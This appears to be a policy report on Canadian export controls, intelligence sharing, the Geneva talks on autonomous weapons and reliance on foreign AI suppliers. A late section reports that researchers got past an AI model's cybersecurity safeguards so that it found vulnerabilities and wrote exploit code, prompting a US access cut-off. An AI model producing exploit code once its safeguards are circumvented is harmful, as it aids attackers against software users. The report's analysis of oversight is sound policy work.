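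In February 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to Sandvine, which then promised to leave dozens of countries and replaced its leadership. The United States lifted the restrictions that October. Sandvine's equipment also had an ordinary use, managing internet traffic, which helps explain why a list of controlled products is a poor way to stop this kind of misuse.

Canada joined the United States and nine other countries in a March 2023 statement against the misuse of commercial spyware. In February 2024, it also took part when Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on the trade in hacking tools. The talks produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, which calls for export controls, checks on governments' suppliers, and independent oversight of governments' own hacking. The code is voluntary, so a Canadian company that ignored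 it would face a penalty only if Ottawa wrote the same rules into law or its contracts.

Canada also buys surveillance technology. In March 2025 Citizen Lab reported possible links between the Ontario Provincial Police and Paragon Solutions, an Israeli spyware company. The evidence, which came from internet addresses and customer records, suggested that the force was a customer but did not show whom it had targeted. Police may have good reasons to break into a suspect's phone with a warrant, but their money also supports companies that sell to governments with no warrant requirement. Canada could refuse to buy from any supplier whose products other governments have used against journalists or dissidents. The United States adopted a similar rule for its federal agencies in 2023.

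In 2018 Citizen Lab found that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Quebec. Citizen Lab linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. Canadian export controls could not have prevented this, because the product never passed through Canada. Only agreement among the countries where spyware companies operate could prevent such cases, which is the best argument for the Pall Mall Process despite its weak rules.

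### End-use promises and catch-all controls

Before approving a risky sale, Canada can ask the buyer for assurances about how it will use the product. Turkey gave such assurances for WESCAM turrets. In 2020 the turrets appeared on Turkish-made drones that Azerbaijan used in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada suspended the permits and, after an investigation, cancelled 29 of them in April 2021 because Turkey had broken its assurances.

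The promises did not keep the turrets out of the war, but they gave Canada clear grounds to stop further sales. The drones' manufacturer then switched to a Turkish camera, which supports the Bloc's point about other suppliers. Canada's wider diplomacy determined how long the penalty lasted, since Canada eased its restrictions in early 2024 after Turkey agreed to let Sweden join NATO.

Buyers' promises would be more reliable if Canada checked them. A permit could require the buyer to let Canadian officials inspect the equipment after delivery, and Global Affairs Canada already lists "post-shipment measures" among its options. For software, the exporter could issue a licence that expires every year unless the company renews it, and the government could tell the company not to renew if the buyer broke its promise. Armies would dislike depending on a foreign company during a war, for the same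 reason that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits, and some would buy elsewhere.

A *catch-all control* requires a permit for an unlisted product because of how the buyer is likely to use it. Canada has one for weapons of mass destruction, so a company needs a permit to export even an ordinary pump that is likely to end up in a chemical weapons plant. The European Union has had one for surveillance since 2021. If a government warns an exporter that a buyer may use an unlisted cyber-surveillance product for repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter must get a licence. An exporter that discovers the risk through its own checks must report it.

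Canada could go further and control the sale of any AI product or online service to a foreign military, police force or intelligence agency when there is a substantial risk of unlawful attacks or repression. This would include renting a Canadian model to a foreign police force, though Parliament would probably have to amend the Act, which covers moving goods and disclosing technology. It would also address ICLMG's concern that a company might develop a tool for a Canadian security agency and then sell it in countries with weak AI rules.

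Companies would say, fairly, that they cannot predict what every customer will do. A vague rule might scare a small firm away from a harmless sale, and a firm that asked no questions could claim it knew nothing. The government could limit the duty to security customers, publish a list of warning signs and promise a quick answer to any company that asks. A Canadian firm would then have to ask questions before selling translation software to a foreign country's secret police, but not before selling it to a school board there.

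### When the export is data

In 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, while he was changing planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry found in 2006 that the RCMP had given US agencies the entire database from its investigation without the usual written limits on how they could use it. The RCMP had also wrongly described Arar as an Islamic extremist. The inquiry concluded that the Americans very likely relied on what the RCMP had told them.

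The RCMP shared its files on Maher Arar with American agencies on a few compact discs. Today an ally could combine the same files with travel, phone and financial records, and use software to flag everyone who had met Arar. An error in the original files would then affect people the RCMP had never investigated.

Canada shares intelligence most widely with its partners in the *Five Eyes*, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. By custom the members do not target each other's citizens, but a Canadian could not enforce this in an American court. CSE is supposed to disguise information that identifies Canadians before it shares metadata. In 2013 it discovered that its systems had not been doing this properly and suspended some of the sharing. The public learned of this in January 2016.

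Disguising names also protects people less than it used to, because an ally's software can identify them by matching their location records to other data. To judge whether a dataset is safe to share, CSE would therefore have to consider what other data its partners hold, which they may not disclose.

### The rules on mistreatment

The *Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act* of 2019 is the closest thing Canada has to an export test for intelligence. Under the Act, cabinet has issued binding directions to the main security agencies and several other departments. The directions bar officials from sharing information if doing so would create a substantial risk that a foreign body would mistreat someone, unless they can reduce the risk, for example by getting assurances. Similar limits apply to requesting information and to using information that probably came from torture.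 NSIRA reviews every year how departments follow the directions.

The directions suit a request about one named person, because an analyst can look up how a country treats prisoners and refuse to send the file. The analyst cannot do that for each of the 500,000 people in a dataset, and doesn't know which of them the ally's software will flag.

The Act defines mistreatment as torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. This clearly covers abuse during an interrogation, much less clearly covers an air strike, and would not ordinarily cover mass surveillance. If CSE sent an ally phone locations and the ally's software used them to build a target list, officials might conclude that the Act did not apply, though they would still have to consider whether Canada was helping with an unlawful attack. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding serious violations of the law of war to the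 Act, with the same "substantial risk" test that applies to rifle exports. NSIRA has told several departments to study how they share information with countries at war, which might show how often the question comes up.

### The CLOUD Act talks

Police share data under different rules. If American police want messages held by a Canadian company, the US government normally asks Canada's justice department for help, and a Canadian judge decides whether to order the company to produce them. This can take months. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government make agreements with other countries under which each country's police can send orders directly to companies in the other. Canada and the United States announced in March 2022 that they were negotiating such an agreement, and they were still negotiating in 2025.

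Canadian police have a lot to gain, because companies such as Google and Meta hold so much of their evidence. But no Canadian judge would check an American order before a Canadian company complied with it. Cynthia Khoo and Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab warned in February 2025 that an agreement could expose people in Canada to American surveillance that falls short of Charter standards.

Britain's data-access agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2022, has safeguards that Canada could copy. American police may not use it to target people located in Britain. Orders must concern serious crime and name a specific account, person or device, so neither side can use them to collect data in bulk. The United States also needs British permission before it uses the data as evidence in a death penalty case.

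That last condition is a useful model because it restricts what the recipient does with data it obtained lawfully. Canada could ask for a similar condition requiring American agencies to get Canadian permission before adding the data to a bulk analysis system, using it to train a model or passing it to an intelligence agency. Without it, police could get one suspect's records through a narrow order, and an analyst could later use the details of everyone in the suspect's contact list for another purpose.

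American police can already use US court orders to obtain data that American cloud companies store in Canada. Refusing to sign an agreement with the United States would therefore protect data held by Canadian companies much more than data held by Microsoft or Amazon.

### Limits on what allies' software may do

Canada could add conditions about AI to its *caveats*, the written conditions that intelligence agencies place on what they share. One might forbid an ally from using a dataset to select targets unless a person had confirmed each target from another source. Another might forbid training a model on the dataset.

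Canada would have trouble checking whether allies obeyed the caveats it places on shared data, because the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) cannot demand an ally's logs. An ally's own lawyers and inspectors can still enforce the caveats, and Canada can share less with a partner it catches breaking them. But caveats work best against carelessness and do little to stop a government that has decided to ignore them.

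A stronger method is for Canada to keep its data and share only the answers to an ally's queries. Suppose an ally has 200 suspects and Canada has a million travel records. Canada could run the 200 names itself and return the 12 that match, instead of sending all the records. The ally would learn what it needed about those 12 without learning about the other people in the records. Canadian officials could check each match for obvious errors, and NSIRA could later see the whole exchange in Canadian logs.

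The ally would have to reveal its suspects, which it may not want to do. A cryptographic technique called *private set intersection* can find the names that appear on both countries' lists without either country showing the other its full list. It is harder to use when names are misspelled or when analysts are looking for a pattern of behaviour rather than specific names. In those cases Canada could run the ally's software on Canadian computers, if the ally agreed.

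The strongest argument against limits on sharing is that Canada receives much more intelligence from the Five Eyes than it contributes. If Canada made sharing slow or legalistic, the Americans might send less, and a warning about an attack in Toronto could arrive late or not at all. But the partners are used to each other's legal limits, and CSE's suspension of some metadata sharing did not end the partnership. Canada could also exempt urgent warnings about threats to life and apply the new limits first to large datasets about people in Canada, where its legal duties are clearest and a delay of a few days would seldom lead to a death.

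## International agreements on AI in war and state surveillance

Export permits and conditions on shared data let Canada influence one customer or ally at a time. An international agreement could hold many states to the same rule, including some that Canada neither supplies nor trusts. If rivals signed, it would also weaken the objection that limits on autonomous weapons put Canadian forces at a disadvantage. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a text that may or may not be binding. They have agreed on much less about surveillance.

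### How the Geneva talks work

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980. They add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used this power to prevent talks on a binding treaty. The rule can also hold up routine business. In November 2025 the parties skipped the general debate at their annual meeting and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

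Consensus keeps the military powers in the talks. Singapore told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama had complained the day before that states had turned consensus into a veto, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Both were right, which is why the talks have been slow.

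The parties held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party can take part. A review conference in 2021 could have ordered treaty negotiations, but Russia, the United States and others resisted, and the parties sent the question back to the group, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reproduces, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

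The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 that diplomats call the *rolling text*, and he revised it as the talks went on. The December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

The rolling text prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as a drone that attacks any source of heat in a city, and regulates the rest. For example, a ship could keep a gun that shoots down missiles automatically, under requirements such as human control and measures to reduce risk. In March 2026, the draft's standard was "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The word "context" lets the standard vary between a missile at sea and a car in a crowded street, but it also lets governments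 dispute what each situation requires.

### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The group adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. Russia, the United States, China and Brazil accepted a common description of these weapons. They also agreed that complying with the law of war requires control and human judgement, and that states must restrict systems that cannot comply.

Negotiators at the UN talks on autonomous weapons cut a lot from earlier drafts to reach a final text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version covers only international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law. The change matters for surveillance and policing because it leaves out human rights law, which is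 the main restraint on a government's use of armed drones against its own citizens in peacetime.

Norway and Ireland listed other losses at the United Nations meeting a few days later. Some of what was lost could have mattered in practice for a drone designed to attack military vehicles, for example.

| Safeguard missing from the final text | What it could have required |
|---|---|
| Legal review after modification | A new check when an update teaches the drone to recognise another type of truck |
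| Human authorisation of major changes to the mission | A person's approval before the drone switches from tanks to supply trucks |
| Predictability and reliability | Evidence of how the drone behaves in fog, snow or jamming |
| Traceability | Records that show investigators why it struck a particular vehicle |

The remaining text is fairly general. Russia accepts human control but says that each state should choose its own "forms and methods". On that reading, Russia could claim that people controlled the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because people chose the gas station as the target and launched the drone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the meeting that the report mostly restates existing principles and does not give developers and soldiers the practical guidance they need. Proposed bans on autonomous weapons that target people, and on unpredictable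 ones, had broad support throughout the talks but were dropped.

Still, governments cannot regulate a weapon without defining it, and for years they had failed to agree on a description. The American delegation named the description and the passages on human judgement as the group's two main advances. If the United States later argues for a looser standard, other states can cite its earlier praise for this text.

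### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other groups asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had said in September that more discussion without negotiation would be unacceptable or inadequate. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each state follows the law.

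Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding agreement at 98 states. The same campaign had counted 130 in August (Stop Killer Robots (2026)), but that figure covered every country that had ever expressed support in any forum. A narrower count by Human Rights Watch in September found 76 states ready to start negotiations on the experts' text, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Those 70 would have been enough to win a simple majority vote to start negotiations.

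Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings at the UN talks on "killer robots", and countries reached the final deal after 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

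The experts have a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they are due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners complained that the parties had shut them out of many discussions.

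Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts were previously asked to list what an instrument might contain and are now asked to write it. But a state that opposes binding rules conceded very little in November, because it can take part for two years, weaken the draft, and then refuse to make it binding. Unless the United States or Russia changes its position, the most likely result in 2028 is a non-binding document about how existing law applies to these weapons.

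### Where Canada stands

It is unclear whether Canada was among the 98 states. Its earlier statements support human control but stop short of asking for a treaty.

The government once sounded more ambitious, with a mandate letter telling the foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban "fully autonomous weapons systems" (Mines Action Canada, *ccw from a distance*). At the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Canada (2019) called the CCW the appropriate forum for the issue, although Russia and the United States could block any ban there.

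In October 2025 Global Affairs Canada (2025) told the UN that it was concerned about "procedural blockages" in the CCW but encouraged by the experts' progress. The 31-minute meeting a month later left no time for speeches, so Canada submitted a written statement. In it, Canada (2025) praised the experts' "incremental progress" and called for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, but did not call for binding rules.

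The words "where it is required" could mean that those rules require human control over every attack, or that a government can do without human control if it thinks a weapon can follow the rules on its own. Canada has therefore been vaguer in Geneva than in its own military strategy, in which the Department of National Defence promises to keep a human in the loop.

More than 20 parties spoke at the September 2026 session on the experts' report, including Canadian allies such as Britain, Germany, Norway and New Zealand. Canada did not speak. Its silence at one meeting is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the pattern.

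### Martin's case for taking a side

The law professor Craig Martin calls this pattern "studied ambiguity". His *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* introduces a paper he wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, before the November conference. He argues that Canada should support negotiations on the rolling text and help turn it into a binding agreement.

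His case rested partly on timing, since the experts' mandate was about to expire and many people saw the November conference as the CCW's last chance to produce serious limits. Support for the rolling text was also growing. ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made on behalf of 42 states, called it "a sufficient basis" for completing the experts' mandate. By March 2026, more than 70 states backed negotiations on it.

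Martin also argued that the text closely matched Canada's stated goals of meaningful human control and respect for the law of war. Canada had given the experts papers on algorithmic bias and on how to build rules around existing law, and it has a history of leading humanitarian treaties. He added that waiting was harmful because militaries had arguably already used weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

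He describes Canada's ambiguity as understandable, and there are plausible reasons for it. Canada's forces fight beside American ones and depend on American equipment. Ottawa also wants to sell more military technology abroad, and its forces may want weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. By not taking a position, Canada can avoid an argument with Washington and still hope to act as a go-between.

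The deadline has now passed, so that part of Martin's argument no longer applies. The draft he was writing about also included language on reliability, traceability and reviews after updates, which has since been removed. Supporting the current text would be easier for Canada, because it adds little to what Canada has already promised, but it would also achieve less.

The rest of his case is at least as strong as before. The experts must recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, and Canada will have to accept their recommendation, oppose it or let others decide. Canada could announce now that it favours a binding protocol without committing to ratify a bad one. Its support would not remove the American or Russian veto, but it could use the next two years to work for particular clauses, such as a new legal review after a major software update and an exemption for defences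 against incoming missiles. Canada would be more convincing if Parliament had already passed similar rules.

### Voluntary commitments

While the Geneva talks continued slowly, states made several weaker promises elsewhere. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, including Canada, which helped lead a working group on accountability in 2024.

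The declaration covers more than weapons. Its measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of the most serious uses, training, tests throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They would apply to target-ranking software, which the CCW text mostly doesn't cover because a person makes the final decision to attack. But the declaration is not legally binding, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. The revised version also dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

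The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 states, including the United States and Canada, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its "Pathways to Action". Canada signed, as did Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

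The document was not especially demanding. It was meant to put into practice ideas from the earlier summits, including human responsibility throughout a system's life. The United States refused to sign even this, which suggests that it objects to more than binding law. Hiebert thinks the middle powers should continue anyway and preserve a code of conduct until the military powers see its value. This is reasonable as long as the signatories follow the code. If Canada wants other states to adopt the code later, it could publish how its forces apply each commitment.

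No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Canada voted for both. The second resolution led to two days of talks in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. Another resolution passed in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States joined Russia in voting no.

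In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a government can support one without accepting limits on its own weapons. That probably explains much of the gap between the 163 states in New York and the 98 in Geneva.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

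In February 2025, Canada also signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. A signature obliges a state not to undermine a treaty's purpose, but the detailed duties bind the state only after it ratifies the treaty and the treaty comes into force.

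The convention requires states to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, keep enough records for people to challenge decisions, provide a way to complain and set up independent oversight. These duties would be useful against misuse of AI by governments, but Article 3 contains two exclusions. One covers the military: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

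The exclusion for intelligence work is less complete. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

If the RCMP used face-matching software to investigate a robbery, the convention would apply, because according to its official explanatory report it covers ordinary law enforcement when national security is not at stake. If CSIS used the same software to map a terrorism suspect's contacts, Canada would not have to follow the convention's rules on risk assessments, records and complaints. Canada would still have to obey the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. But the Covenant has no provisions specific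 to AI, and states disagree about how far it protects foreigners abroad, who are the main subjects of CSE's work.

Shared databases are harder to classify. The border agency, for example, might use a single tool to screen travellers for both smuggling and terrorism. The government would decide which uses concern national security, and the convention has no court to overrule it. The convention's members review each other's progress through reports and meetings.

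States are "not required" to apply the convention to national security, but they may. When Canada ratifies, it could commit by statute to applying the rules on risk assessment and record-keeping to CSIS and CSE, with NSIRA checking compliance in private. Canada could do this without any other country's agreement. It has no similar option for defence, which the convention excludes, but it could still copy the convention's rules into military orders.

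Some privacy agreements already cover intelligence agencies. In 2022 Canada and the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. It covers both national security and policing and calls for a legal basis, prior approval, oversight and redress, but it is not binding. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, goes further and requires independent supervision of data processing for national security and defence. Countries outside Europe can join, and Argentina and Uruguay have ratified it. Joining Convention 108+ would probably do more to limit state surveillance than ratifying the AI convention, though it too allows exceptions for national security. The spyware code that Canada helped negotiate is voluntary and deals with a narrower problem.

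### The landmine precedent

Canada has previously led states in negotiating outside a deadlocked Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In May 1996, the convention's parties agreed on revised landmine rules that restricted the weapons but did not ban them. That October, Canada hosted sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised them by inviting them back within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

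Unlike in the CCW, governments joined the Ottawa Process only if they accepted the goal of a ban, so opponents could not weaken the treaty from inside. Austria wrote a draft, and officials revised it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the ICRC supplied evidence from hospitals and minefields and pressured hesitant governments. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, two-thirds of the states could outvote the rest. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

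The treaty achieved a lot even though the largest military powers did not join. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. According to the campaign's annual survey, recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them back above 6,000 in 2024. The legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. The United States never joined but hardly used the mines for many years, which suggests that the stigma also affected countries outside the treaty.

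A similar process for autonomous weapons would have enough interested states. Under the Oslo voting rule, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties could adopt a text. Even if a dozen of the 98 states that supported binding rules in November were not CCW parties, the other 86 could have adopted one.

But the comparison with mines has limits. Mines were old and cheap, and many retired officers thought armies could manage without them, whereas autonomous drones are new and becoming more useful, especially where jamming cuts off the pilot. A complete ban on mines was also easier to explain than most proposals for autonomous weapons, which would ban some and regulate others. Even strong supporters of binding rules disagree about moving the talks out of the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in September but warned against such a move because competing forums could deepen divisions. Martin thinks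 few other forums could produce rules quickly.

The way states completed the Arms Trade Treaty might avoid this problem. They negotiated it at a UN conference that worked by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Canada could take full part in the CCW talks until 2028 and say now that it will support a General Assembly vote if one or two states block a good draft. Those states would then have a reason to compromise, because a veto in Geneva would no longer be final. The United States and Russia could still refuse to join, and how much pressure a coalition of smaller countries could put on them is a separate question.

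### What the withdrawals show

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and bars a country at war from leaving until the war is over.

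These governments cared about humanitarian law, but they decided they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while a dangerous neighbour kept it. They might make the same decision about autonomous drones, and probably sooner, since both sides in the war in Ukraine are already testing them. A treaty that banned every autonomous weapon could therefore easily lose the countries most likely to need to defend themselves. A ban on systems that target people, with rules for those that attack tanks or incoming missiles, would require these countries to give up less.

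About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, so the withdrawals have not destroyed it. But they create practical problems for Canada, which leads a NATO brigade in Latvia. Latvian soldiers can now legally lay anti-personnel mines, but the Canadians serving beside them cannot. An autonomous weapons treaty could likewise put allies in the same headquarters under different legal obligations, and Canada would have to settle the rules for joint operations before a crisis.

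The landmine treaty lets a member that is not at war leave on six months' notice. A new treaty could require a year's notice and a meeting at which the departing state explains its reasons. This would give allies time to offer other help, though it wouldn't stop a frightened government from leaving.

### Checking software

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on mines, which inspectors can count and watch soldiers destroy. A software update could turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that chooses its own targets, so inspectors would learn very little from looking at the aircraft. They would learn more from reading the software, but no army wants to show a rival how its weapons recognise targets, and an army could install different software once the inspectors had left.

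Some evidence survives an attack. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's target list, but only because its modules were unencrypted, and a government trying to hide a violation would encrypt them. A ban on targeting people would give investigators something specific to look for, though a program that recognises people wouldn't prove a violation, because a drone might need to recognise people to avoid them.

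States could also make records that are difficult to falsify. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep a cryptographically sealed record of each attack. Suppose a Canadian drone destroys a truck. Its software saves the video and the operator's time-stamped commands, and calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Canada sends only the fingerprint to an international body. If another state later claims that nobody approved the attack, Canada can show the file to agreed inspectors, who recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the original.

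The method protects military secrets unless there is a dispute. But it shows only that nobody changed the file after Canada sent the fingerprint, so a dishonest army could invent a record before sending its fingerprint, or not report the attack at all. Inspectors would need satellite images, wreckage or witnesses to discover that a record was missing. Losing a drone in combat could also destroy the record, unless the drone had already transmitted it.

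Weak verification is a good reason to expect less from a treaty on autonomous weapons, but not to reject one. The landmine treaty relies mainly on members' own reports and on campaigners who check them, and most members have complied. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably restrain states that care about their reputation but have less effect on others, so Canada would still need defences against banned drones.

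States could begin with the voluntary exchanges the United States proposed in September, in which each would explain how it tests and reviews these weapons. Canada could publish the number of reviews it carries out and invite allies to watch a test. Target-ranking software would be harder to check by any of these methods, because it leaves no wreckage at the site of an attack and the weapon used may be an ordinary bomb.

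## Dependence on foreign suppliers and joint action by middle powers

A US government decision can change the software that Canadian agencies use much faster than a treaty on autonomous weapons could, since a treaty would take years to have that effect, if states ever agreed on one. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and within hours nobody in Canada could use them.

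### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. The letter did not detail the security concern, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department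 had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the exploit task to other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. If so, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not explained its side in as much detail.

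On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to the company, it stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised US officials earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "ensure alignment across the US Government". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.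 The problem went beyond one company, as Axios also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a government request.

The direct damage in Canada was probably small, since customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to older models. It would have been much worse if the order had covered a model that the border agency or the military had relied on for two years.

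### How a cut-off undoes a safeguard

An agency that loses access to a model can also lose the checks it built around that model. If DND had spent weeks testing a model that summarises intelligence reports, and the supplier withdrew it during a crisis, analysts would still have new reports to summarise. They would probably use whatever other model was available, even though nobody had measured how often it made mistakes.

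A milder version of this problem already occurs with Fable 5. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A department that had tested only Fable 5 would therefore get some of its answers from a model it had not tested.

The classifier also shows how a foreign government can change a product that Canadians use. Anthropic built it in about two weeks, working closely with US officials. Canadian customers had no say, and someone at CSE who uses the model to examine malicious code might now find that it refuses more often. The change may well have been sensible, but a Canadian test result from early June would no longer have applied to the product on sale in July.

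Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. This helps it catch attackers, but it also means an American court might be able to order it to hand over a month of Canadian prompts. A government customer might negotiate different terms.

Canada can ask for contract clauses against all of this, but no American company can promise to disobey the American government. Early access to a model does not bring much influence either. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access to the model along with everyone else.

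Running a copy of the model on Canadian servers would help more. The Pentagon's copy of Claude kept working on systems Anthropic could not access, and a Canadian copy could too. But the US government could still forbid the company to send updates or a replacement, and it might insist that the copy itself remained subject to American export law.

### What $2 billion buys

The government is responding to this dependence mainly by building more computing capacity in Canada. In 2024 it committed $2 billion over five years to computing power for Canadian researchers and AI companies, according to Signal49. In April 2026 it opened applications to build a public supercomputer, and in May it said it was advancing work with the telecommunications company TELUS on large data centres (Government of Canada (2026)).

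These sums are small by the industry's standards. Meta's data centre in Alberta, at about $13 billion, costs six and a half times the whole federal commitment of $2 billion. Bell Canada plans a $52.5 billion, 1.2-gigawatt AI hub in Saskatchewan, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). At that price, about $44 million per megawatt, $2 billion would buy roughly 46 megawatts.

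In the November 2026 budget, the government set a larger goal of 500 megawatts for Canadian AI companies. That would cost about $22 billion at Bell's price, so ministers are counting on private investors, whom they plan to attract by promising to cover some losses (*backstops*) and to buy capacity (*offtake agreements*). They have not yet said who would get to use the capacity.

Even 500 megawatts probably would not make Canada independent in frontier AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that most countries will never have frontier AI.

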